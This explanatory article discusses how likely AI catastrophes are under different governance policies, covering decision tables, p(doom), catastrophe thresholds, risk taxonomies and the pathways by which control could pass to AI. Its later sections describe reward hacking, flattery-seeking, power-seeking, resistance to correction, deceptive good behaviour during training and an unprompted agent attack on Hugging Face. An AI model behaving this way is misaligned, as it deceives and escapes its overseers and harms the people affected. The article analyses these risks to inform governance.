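# Catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI and their likelihood under different governance policies

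## What an assessment of AI catastrophes under different policies involves

An assessment of AI catastrophes under different policies compares the policies that governments and companies might adopt by estimating how likely advanced AI is to cause very large-scale harm under each. The approach comes from decision analysis, long used in engineering and public health, but there is no settled way to apply it to AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes legislators who face many bills and conflicting expert testimony, with no standard method for comparing policies.

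Advanced AI means systems that match or outperform skilled people across a wide range of intellectual work and can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A catastrophe is harm above a stated threshold of deaths, losses or institutional damage, though sources set different thresholds. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

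### The four inputs and the table they form

The assessment has four inputs. The first is a list of outcomes, meaning the end results the world might reach, including good ones. The second is a list of policies, each specified closely enough that two readers would picture the same rules and enforcement. One of these is usually business as usual, in which existing practices continue and nobody adds measures aimed at AI. The third is a probability for every outcome under every policy. The fourth is a goal, meaning a stated standard for judging which outcomes are better.

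These inputs form a table with policies as rows and outcomes as columns. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Policy | No catastrophe | Catastrophe, then recovery | Lasting loss of control to AI | Lasting concentration of power | Value of the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | 80% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 86.4 |
| Mandatory testing of new models | 84% | 8% | 4% | 4% | 89.2 |
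| One state-run project, all others closed | 83% | 6% | 2% | 9% | 87.5 |
| *Value of the outcome under the goal* | *100* | *60* | *0* | *10* | |

The value of a policy is the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's probability under that policy times its value under the goal. In symbols, with *a* for a policy, *o* for an outcome, P for probability and U for value:

V(a) = Σ P(o under a) × U(o)

For mandatory testing this gives 0.84 × 100 + 0.08 × 60 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.04 × 10 = 89.2, the highest of the three. The ranking depends on the goal as well as the probabilities. If the assessor valued a lasting concentration of power above 44 instead of at 10, the state-run project would rank first, even with the same probabilities.

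The sum is meaningful only if two conditions hold. First, the outcomes must be mutually exclusive and cover every case, so that the probabilities in each row add up to 100 per cent. Second, the columns must be fine enough to reflect a policy's downsides. Suppose a policy prevents catastrophe but also prevents most of the new medicines that AI would have brought. "No catastrophe" is then worth less in that row than in the others, so the assessor has to split the column.

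When only one bad event matters, the formula reduces to one familiar from insurance, in which expected loss equals the probability of the event times the average loss if it happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out this identity for existential risk and notes that it provides neither the probability nor the size of the loss. Analysts still have to estimate the probability and choose how to value humanity's future.

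*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real table of how likely catastrophes are under different policies. It reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds, and could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They judged each risk to 2030 under two scenarios, business as usual and "pragmatic mitigations". Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, and above 10 per cent for five with mitigations.

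That is two rows and 24 columns, but the formula does not work on them. Eighteen risks at 10 per cent or more add up to at least 180 per cent, so the risks must overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The top level of the severity scale also groups a million deaths with authoritarian lock-in, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes grouped this way may not be equally bad. They present the figures as a summary of expert belief, which is the right way to read them.

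*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a different way of filling the cells. Standing teams would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and separate groups of insurers and risk analysts would estimate how probable and how costly each one is. The two groups would then repeat the exercise, each learning from the other. Separating the tasks is useful because a vivid story tends to feel likely, and a group with no stake in it can assign it a lower probability.

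### Why a single p(doom) figure cannot guide policy

Public debate mostly uses a much simpler number, "P(doom)", which is a person's subjective probability that AI will bring about an existentially catastrophic outcome. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports figures of about 10 to 25 per cent from the heads of leading AI companies, and estimates from other well-known researchers range from below 0.01 per cent to above 99 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom) and that people differ on which scenarios count as doom.

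In the invented table, the definition of doom changes which policy looks best. If doom means either of the two lasting outcomes, its probability is 10 per cent under business as usual, 8 per cent with mandatory testing and 11 per cent with the state-run project, which makes the project the worst choice. If doom means only loss of control to AI, the figures are 6, 4 and 2 per cent, and the project is the best choice. Real estimates also depend on the definition. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, gave two figures that could each be taken as his p(doom): about 50 per cent for humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20 per cent for extinction.

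Estimates also differ in their time spans and conditions. Christiano's covers the period after powerful AI exists. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gives 50 per cent if somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, estimated in September 2026 a chance above 10 per cent of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the same figure for "this decade", which has about four years left.

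More importantly, such a figure doesn't show how much the forecaster thinks policy would change the risk. An unconditional forecast averages the risk under every policy the forecaster thinks possible, weighted by how likely each policy is. Two forecasters could therefore both put the risk at 10 per cent but disagree about policy. Anna thinks the risk is 20 per cent without strong rules and 5 per cent with them, and sees a two-in-three chance that governments adopt them. Ben thinks the risk is 10 per cent whatever governments do. Anna should support strong rules even if they have considerable drawbacks, but Ben should not accept any drawbacks for rules that he thinks would leave the risk unchanged.

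This also explains how someone can give a high figure and still sound hopeful. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in the 10 to 25 per cent range. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to the idea that AI has "some fixed, random probability of disaster", and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. The two positions are compatible if he doubts that people will make those choices.

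Sienicki and Sienicki hold that a single probability can still be informative when its time horizon, deployment assumptions, evidence and definition of the endpoint are all clear. A broader doubt is that nobody can give a meaningful probability for an event without precedent, and this applies to every cell of the policy table too. *The Economics of p(doom)* takes this doubt seriously enough to use illustrative scenarios rather than predict the true value.

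An assessor can rank two policies without a full forecast, by estimating only how the likelihood of each outcome differs between them. People who disagree widely about the level of risk may still agree that a measure lowers it. Researchers can also study some of the steps between a policy and its outcomes. They can estimate how often monitoring catches a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and how often an intervention then works. How far results from today's systems apply to much more capable ones remains a matter of judgement.

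### Conditional probability and causal effect

Each cell of the table should give the probability of the outcome if someone put the policy in force. This is easily confused with the conditional probability, which is the probability of the outcome in cases where the policy happens to be in force. For example, houses with a fire engine outside suffer far more fire damage than houses without one, but sending the engines away wouldn't reduce the damage, because the fire is the reason for both the engine and the damage.

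Governments may likewise adopt strict AI rules mainly after AI has proved dangerous. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. In the hard case, the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent without strict rules and 20 per cent with them. In the easy case, it is 4 per cent without them and 2 per cent with them. Imposing the rules in both cases would therefore reduce the overall chance of catastrophe from 17 per cent to 11 per cent, a causal effect of six percentage points. But if governments adopt the rules 80 per cent of the time in the hard case and 20 per cent of the time in the easy one, the chance of catastrophe is 16.4 per cent where rules are adopted and 9.2 per cent where they are not. The rules appear harmful in this comparison because governments adopt them mostly when AI is hard to control.

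The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. States that already trust one another are more likely to sign a treaty on AI, and their trust would have lowered the risk of conflict even without the treaty. Statisticians write P(o | a) for the conditional probability and P(o | do(a)) for the probability that results from adopting *a*. The formula for V(a) requires the second. An expert who is asked "what is the risk, given an international treaty?" may well estimate the first, by picturing the kind of world in which treaties get signed.

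A causal estimate also has to include how others would react to a policy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a US slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, contrary to the common assumption that they would keep their present speed and take the lead. Chinese developers gain speed by following closely behind American ones, partly by training on the output of American models, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy. The article puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow in this way. If the argument is right, a US slowdown would shrink the American lead by less than a simple projection implies, though the size of the effect depends on rough estimates of how much the copying helps.

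### Why the question became practical in 2026

Calls to pause AI go back to at least 2023, but in 2026 they began to come from the people building it. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems would soon do AI research themselves, and that any company or country would be at too great a disadvantage if it slowed down alone. The signatories, who included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown itself. In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He cited AI's growing role in building its successors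 and an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Other company heads made similar calls within days, as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported, while China called the idea a Cold War tactic. Once developers themselves ask for a slower pace, governments have to choose how to bring it about. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, supported the measures in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

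By the end of November the proposals had become more specific. Amodei outlined a law with five elements, including compulsory risk assessments and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day waiting period and had already delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI reasoned that even a perfectly aligned system could end up outside human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

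Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules, and David Krueger, who heads the nonprofit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that "we need to stop AI now". Optimists in the same article see no need for a halt. They expect people and institutions to fix problems as they appear, as they did with earlier technologies, and some fear that needless rules would make the United States lose its lead.

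Even people who favour slowing down base their proposals on very different estimates. Lifland (2026) replied to Amodei on 1 December on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group's model suggests that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would put off the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland says is probably a slight underestimate. Estimating how a delay would change the probability of catastrophe also requires judging what people would do with the time. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making it very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably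 require an international agreement.

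## Drawing the map of outcomes

Anyone who wants to estimate how a waiting period or a treaty would change the probability of catastrophe must first decide which events count as one. The thresholds in published definitions differ by a factor of millions. Researchers' lists of AI risks don't settle the question, because most sort risks by source and a policy table needs columns for outcomes.

### How much harm makes a catastrophe

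California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of frontier models, sets a low threshold for catastrophe. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

Saeri and colleagues set their experts a much higher threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and also included civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives "several million fatalities" as an example, along with severe disruption of the global social and political order. The highest death threshold comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest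 that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, or a tenth of everyone alive. That is 16 million times the number in SB 53. Saeri and colleagues cite the gap between a million and 800 million deaths as one reason forecasting tournaments produced much lower probabilities than their panel.

Definitions of existential catastrophe specify no death toll. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the two best-known, both by philosophers. Nick Bostrom's covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's concerns humanity specifically, and covers its extinction or a decline in its prospects from which it cannot recover.

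| Source | Deaths | Financial or property loss | Political or social damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | More than 50, counting serious injuries | More than $1 billion | None |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in, among others |
| Chin | Several million | No figure | Severe disruption of the global order |
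| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | About 800 million | None | None |
| Bostrom and Ord | No figure short of extinction | None | Permanent loss of most of the future's potential |

A plague that killed four billion people would pass every death threshold in the table, but it would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. A seizure of power that nobody could ever reverse might be existential even if it killed no one. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat existential catastrophe as a family of end points rather than as the far end of a single scale of damage.

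### Deaths, money and democracy on one scale

Saeri and colleagues gave their experts a five-level scale, from negligible to catastrophic, that describes each level for ten kinds of harm. The middle level includes both up to 99 deaths and systematic voter suppression. The next level includes up to a million deaths and an authoritarian takeover. The top level includes a total surveillance state, along with the million deaths and authoritarian lock-in mentioned earlier. Lock-in means an arrangement of power or values that has become practically irreversible.

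Even deaths and financial losses are hard to compare on one scale. A threshold of $100 billion or a million deaths equates one death with $100,000, while the thresholds in SB 53 equate one death or serious injury with $20 million. An expert who uses the scale has to treat the two harms as equally severe at the boundary, although neither pair was meant to put a price on a life. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so on this scale it was catastrophic for property but one level lower for deaths.

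Financial thresholds also need a time span. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage (Critch and Russell, 2023, *TASRA*). The loss briefly reached ten times the panel's threshold, but hardly anyone would call the episode a catastrophe.

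The loss of democracy is even harder to place. Someone who cares mainly about how many people suffer, and for how long, will rank a permanent tyranny over billions far above a disaster that kills a million. Others may think no loss of political rights is as bad as mass killing, particularly if the regime keeps its subjects fed and healthy. Evidence about AI cannot settle this disagreement. Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

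A common scale lets a survey compare different kinds of harm. A survey that counted only deaths could not compare an AI-enabled dictatorship with an AI-enabled pandemic, and it would almost entirely miss concentration of power, in which a small group uses AI to gain power that others can no longer check. But a common scale hides which harm an expert had in mind. Two experts may both give a risk a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, one thinking of a $100 billion loss and the other of a million deaths. The scale also had no column for harm to AI systems themselves, and experts found the welfare of AI so hard to rate that the team left it out of the main figures.

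When comparing policies, it would be better to estimate deaths, losses and political outcomes separately, then weigh them against one another as part of the goal, where readers can see the weighting and object to it.

### Dividing risks by cause, intent, speed and type

Thresholds determine how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic. An assessor also has to divide the outcomes under consideration into categories. Researchers have divided AI risks in several ways, mostly to find remedies.

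*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks into four categories by cause: malicious use, an AI race in which competition leads companies and states to deploy unsafe systems, accidents within the organisations that build AI, and rogue AIs that people fail to control. These categories suggest countermeasures, such as restricting access to dangerous models to prevent malicious use and coordinating internationally to prevent a race. But one catastrophe can have several of these causes. In one of the paper's examples, a race leads a company to spend less on security, somebody leaks its model, and a malicious user obtains it. An attack with that model would belong in three of the four categories.

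Critch and Russell avoid the problem by sorting harms with a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology:

1. Did a unified group create it? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility, as in the flash crash.
2. Did the creators expect a major effect on society? If not, the harm was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it was "worse than expected".
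4. Did they intend harm? If not, they showed wilful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, this is criminal weaponisation; if so, it is state weaponisation.

The method comes from fault-tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. Each harm belongs to exactly one endpoint of the tree, so the six types cover every harm without overlapping. Critch and Russell point out that a classification can do this without being useful, as it would if it sorted harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month. They chose to sort by accountability because it shows where to look for new risks and whom a policy should target.

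Even so, the tree's types cannot serve as the columns of a policy table, because a single type can include outcomes that differ greatly in value under any sensible goal. In one story of diffused responsibility, a network of fully automated companies gradually uses up the resources people need. The story's possible endings, all of the same type, range from people shutting the network down and enduring decades of economic dislocation to human extinction.

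Another way to divide the risks is by speed. According to Kasirzadeh, most writing on existential risk from AI assumes a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Ord defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risk with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses weaken society until a moderate shock causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar, since emissions that seem minor individually add up to a large effect.

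Her argument matters for the table because an assessor who counts only events above a threshold will miss the build-up. Surveys may have the same bias, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, because experts may find it easier to picture a catastrophic attack than a catastrophic drift in the economy. Still, the two kinds of risk can lead to the same outcome. They differ in their pathways, the sequences of events that lead from AI development to an outcome. Neither kind covers the possibility that people hand over control to AI step by step until they can no longer take it back, without an abrupt disaster or a final shock.

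Chin argues for describing each risk along several dimensions at once. There are seven:

- whether anybody intends the harm
- whether the AI causes it through its capability or its failure
- whether people, AI systems or both are the source
- whether one agent is involved or many
- whether the causal chain is linear or runs through feedback loops
- whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others
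- whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one

The options can be combined in 192 ways. Chin examines six of these combinations, which are commonly discussed risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that shape important events.

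The profiles help in choosing safeguards, because a measure such as checking customers' identities may work against more than one intentional harm. Some labels are debatable. For example, Chin classes the harm from weapons of mass destruction as "internalized", meaning that it falls mainly on those involved in the activity, but most victims of an engineered pandemic would be bystanders. A profile also describes how a harm arises rather than how large it is, so two risks with identical profiles could differ a thousandfold in the number of people they kill.

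### Why overlapping risks cannot be added

The MIT AI Risk Repository has the broadest list, sorting 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The subdomains, which are the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues' panel assessed, range from discrimination and loss of privacy to power centralisation and AI that pursues its own goals.

The outcomes in a policy table must exclude one another because, for any two events,

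P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

and the last term is zero only if both cannot happen. The size of that term can change the answer completely. Take the 18 risks that the panel put at 10 per cent or more under business as usual, and suppose each stands at exactly 10 per cent. If all 18 catastrophes always happened together, the chance of at least one would be 10 per cent. If they were independent, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, think the catastrophes are probably correlated, and warn against inferring that at least one is likely.

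Some of the definitions overlap. "Power centralisation" includes growing inequality, which also has its own subdomain. The description of misaligned AI includes systems that use dangerous capabilities to seek power, and the description of "dangerous capabilities" includes misaligned systems that cause mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" make other harms more likely, so almost any catastrophe could count under them as well. For example, a company in a race might skip its safety tests, regulators might lack the power to stop it, and its misaligned model might use its hacking skills to bring down the electricity supply of several countries. That event belongs under competitive dynamics, governance failure, misalignment and dangerous capabilities. If each of the four has a 10 per cent probability that consists entirely of this event, adding them gives 40 per cent, although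 the event has only a 10 per cent chance of happening.

One passage in the study describes the taxonomy as designed to be mutually exclusive, but another says that each risk was assigned to the most relevant domain without treating the domains as exclusive. The most likely explanation is that each written description of a risk can be assigned to one domain, even though an actual event would match descriptions in several. That is enough for organising literature, but it doesn't allow the domains' probabilities to be added together.

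### A division by end state

A policy table needs a classification like the tree of Critch and Russell, but with questions about how history turns out. Five outcomes are enough to begin with, and the order of the questions keeps them apart:

1. Have all humans died? If so, the outcome is extinction.
2. If not, do AI systems hold control that people can never take back? Then AI systems are permanently in control, with humans alive.
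3. If not, does a small group of people hold power that everyone else can never check or remove? Then a small human group is permanently in control.
4. If not, did a catastrophe above the stated threshold occur, from which humanity recovers? Then the outcome is a recoverable catastrophe.
5. Every other history counts as none of these.

Each possible history gets the first label that fits, so the five probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Extinction has its own column here, unlike in the invented table of policies above, because people who survive under AI control might live well or badly.

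The order matters because the permanent outcomes would otherwise overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish biological extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment, and note that these can coincide. Extinction, for example, also ends all human influence. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome therefore does not generally give the chance of avoiding all three.

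In this division, AI control means that people have lost meaningful agency, not just that AI does much of the work. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people can keep that agency without supervising every action, so long as they can still shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. A country could therefore let AI run its power grid, courts and army without losing control, provided its citizens can take those tasks away again. Control has passed to AI if no elected government could change what the systems do, even if the country still holds elections.

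Control by a small human group needs its own column because definitions of disempowerment often leave unclear whether it counts. If one ruler commands every AI system, "humanity" still has influence in the sense that one human does. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence must be distributed among people. Hendrycks and colleagues are clearer, and count an unshakable global totalitarian regime as an existential risk. A single column would hide the drawback of a policy like the state-run project in the invented table, which reduces one kind of control and increases the other.

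### Three hard cases

Suppose a general uses AI to take over the world, rules for thirty years without anybody able to remove him, and then loses control of the systems that keep him in power. Under the five questions this is permanent AI control, because his own rule didn't last. That classification is consistent, but it counts some of the harm of coups as loss of control to AI. The invented figures for business as usual are 6 per cent for lasting loss of control to AI and 4 per cent for lasting concentration of power. If 2 of the 6 points came about through a dictator, a policy that prevented all such seizures of power could affect those 2 points as well as the 4 for concentration of power, or 6 in total. An assessor should therefore record the pathway as well as the end state.

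This case is harder to classify if the general never formally loses power. He still gives orders, but AI systems control what information reaches him and which orders take effect. Whatever his title, the classification then depends on whether he could shut the systems down or replace them if he wanted to.

In the next case, a war and an engineered plague leave 10,000 people alive on scattered islands. Sienicki and Sienicki would not count this as extinction until the last survivor had died, even if the survivors could no longer have children. If the survivors' descendants rebuild a complex society after a thousand years, the outcome is a recoverable catastrophe, in the same column as a disaster that kills two million people and from which the world economy recovers within a decade. That column is too wide. An assessor could split it at a higher threshold, such as the 800 million deaths used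 in the forecasting tournament.

But the islanders might also survive without ever being able to rebuild. They are not extinct and nobody rules them, so this outcome falls under "none of these", along with the best futures imaginable. The five-way division therefore needs a sixth column for permanent collapse whenever a policy affects the risk of war or pandemics. An assessor who considers permanent collapse too unlikely to matter can leave it under "none of these", but should say so, because that is itself a probability judgement.

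Finally, suppose people gradually and willingly give way to successors, whether altered descendants or artificial minds, until the human species disappears. The first question classifies this as extinction. Under Bostrom's definition it might not be a catastrophe, since the definition concerns intelligent life that began on Earth, and such life would continue. Under Ord's wording, the answer depends on whether the successors count as humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki class biological extinction as existential because they assume it would also end the relevant prospects for humanity's future. They accept that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects must define continuity and revise the classification. Experts who combine replacement by successors with violent extinction will give figures that nobody can compare, so the simplest solution for a policy table is to give replacement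 its own column. Its value can then be judged separately under each goal.

### What makes a catastrophe recoverable

Sienicki and Sienicki count a catastrophe as recoverable if people keep or regain enough capacity for a viable civilisation and meaningful influence over its course, even if the world never returns to what it was. This criterion is separate from how large a disaster is or how long it lasts. A collapse lasting centuries can still be recoverable, and of two catastrophes that kill equally many people, one may leave survivors with the knowledge and working institutions to rebuild while the other does not.

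This creates a problem of evidence, because nobody can observe permanence. A society that has not recovered by 2100 could still recover later. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend reporting such an event only as a failure to recover by that date. Calling it irreversible requires explaining why every realistic means of recovery is gone. A low estimated chance of recovery is not enough, since it expresses uncertainty about the future and unlikely recoveries can happen.

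The point applies equally to dictators and AI systems, since both may look immovable for decades. Surveys could address this by asking how likely an arrangement is to be in place on a given date and, separately, what would prevent anyone from ending it afterwards. Experts who agree on the first question might disagree entirely on the second.

Sienicki and Sienicki also show how recovery enters the arithmetic. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe, E any of the permanent outcomes, and Q the probability of avoiding all the permanent outcomes if the catastrophe happens. Then

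P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening and Q is 80 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe followed by recovery is then 8 per cent, and the chance of one that leads to a permanent outcome is 2 per cent. If there is also a 3 per cent chance that people lose control gradually without any catastrophe, the total chance of a permanent outcome is 5 per cent. The remaining 87 per cent covers cases with neither a catastrophe nor a gradual loss of control.

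The last term in the formula conflicts with common usage. Chin treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues define them as catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. If catastrophe means deaths or losses, both definitions exclude a future in which humanity gradually becomes powerless amid peace and prosperity. The table would then omit the 3 per cent and give no reason to prefer a policy that prevents this outcome.

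A better policy can have a lower chance of recovery. Suppose that in the same example a new measure prevents mostly the milder disasters, cutting recoverable catastrophes from 8 to 2 per cent and unrecoverable ones from 2 to 1 per cent. Q falls from 80 to about 67 per cent, because a larger share of the remaining catastrophes are unrecoverable. Yet the measure makes both recoverable catastrophes and permanent outcomes less likely, with permanent outcomes falling from 5 to 4 per cent.

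## How control could pass to AI systems

AI systems could gain lasting control suddenly or gradually, with or without human extinction. In the sudden pathway, they take control despite people's efforts to stop them. In the gradual pathway, companies, governments and individuals keep handing decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. The difference matters for policy because testing new models for deception might prevent a sudden takeover but would do little about a gradual loss of control in an economy that no longer needs workers.

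### The sudden pathway

The argument for a sudden loss of control has five steps: developers build highly capable systems, some of these systems pursue goals nobody intended, they gain access and resources, people fail to correct them, and the loss of control becomes permanent. Some forecasters multiply probabilities for steps like these to estimate the overall risk. But each step first needs its own support because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, evidence for one does not automatically support the rest.

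For control to pass to AI systems, someone must first build AI that could win a contest against people. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main arguments. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's version concerns systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand their strategic situation. Leonard Dung, also a philosopher, argues that such systems are feasible by 2100 and that developers will build them because each has reasons to go ahead even if all would be safer holding back. The pathway ends at this step if the technology stalls or if governments enforce limits on what developers may build. The physicist Anthony Aguirre sees the danger in the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. On his view, a government could allow a highly intelligent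 program that only designs drugs and cannot act by itself.

Next, some of these systems must pursue unintended goals. This can happen when developers reward the wrong thing and a system learns to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. It can also happen when the reward is right but the system learns a different goal that earned the same reward in training. Suppose a company trains an AI to write accurate audits, and its managers approve every accurate audit during training. The AI may learn to seek approval rather than accuracy, and nobody would notice until it worked for managers who preferred flattering audits.

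An unintended goal is more dangerous if it gives the system a reason to resist correction. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and less easily if it is switched off, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Uuk and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Turner and colleagues that, for agents trained by reward, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power by keeping many options open. But the proof is about optimal behaviour, and real systems may not be close to optimal. Sienicki and Sienicki also caution that not every capable AI must seek power.

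Better training could prevent this step, and tests before release could reveal that training had failed. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, argued in 2022 that tests may not be enough. A model that understands its situation could behave well during training because good behaviour leads to deployment, then act differently once it has more power. If she is right, good behaviour under observation is weak evidence that the most capable models are safe.

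Even a system with a dangerous goal can do little without computers, money or people who will act for it. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends limiting access directly, because developers can do this without first settling what a model is capable of or inclined to do. It proposes controlling where an organisation uses the system, what tools and connections the system has, and what it may do without approval. For example, an AI that orders supplies for a hospital may need to see stock levels, but it does not need the power to approve its own payments. However, access also makes AI useful, so commercial pressure works against these limits.

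For control to pass to an AI system, people must also fail to correct it. They may not notice the problem in time, may be unable to reach every copy of the system, or may depend on it too heavily to turn it off. A government might know that the software balancing its power grid is unsafe and still keep it running, because shutting it down would black out the country. Independent monitoring helps people notice problems in time, and manual backups make it easier to turn off a system they depend on.

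Sienicki and Sienicki describe the balance between AI and its safeguards as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems, both at time *t*. If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them widens. There is no agreed measure of either quantity, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety, while a constant one may already be unsafe.

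Finally, AI systems would have to keep control indefinitely. They would need electricity, new chips and repairs. If they still relied on people for any of these, workers could end their control by refusing to work, unless the systems could coerce or deceive them. Human extinction would require more than lasting control, since people live in many places and can adapt to severe disruption. Anyone arguing that AI would kill everyone must therefore explain both how governments would lose control and why people could not adapt and survive anywhere.

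### The gradual pathway

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control without any AI system plotting to take it. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people make deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without human work and cooperation. AI could remove that dependence, which they consider easy to overlook.

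People have money to spend mainly because employers need their labour. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the customer also has a job. If AI does the work instead, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what people want.

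Competition drives the shift of control to AI, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide faster. Expectations of automation speed up the shift, since few people will train for years for a job they think AI will soon do. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before AI can do every task, so rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

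States have depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded government to a "rentier state", which gets much of its income from a resource such as oil and so has less need to please its citizens. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to obey. Automated police and armies would remove that check, and AI surveillance could make protest much harder. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to draft, interpret and carry out laws.

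Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems create and pass on much of a society's culture, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about it entered the training data of later models, and users could then easily bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, and the example shows that AI can help a cultural pattern persist, but not that such patterns will come to dominate.

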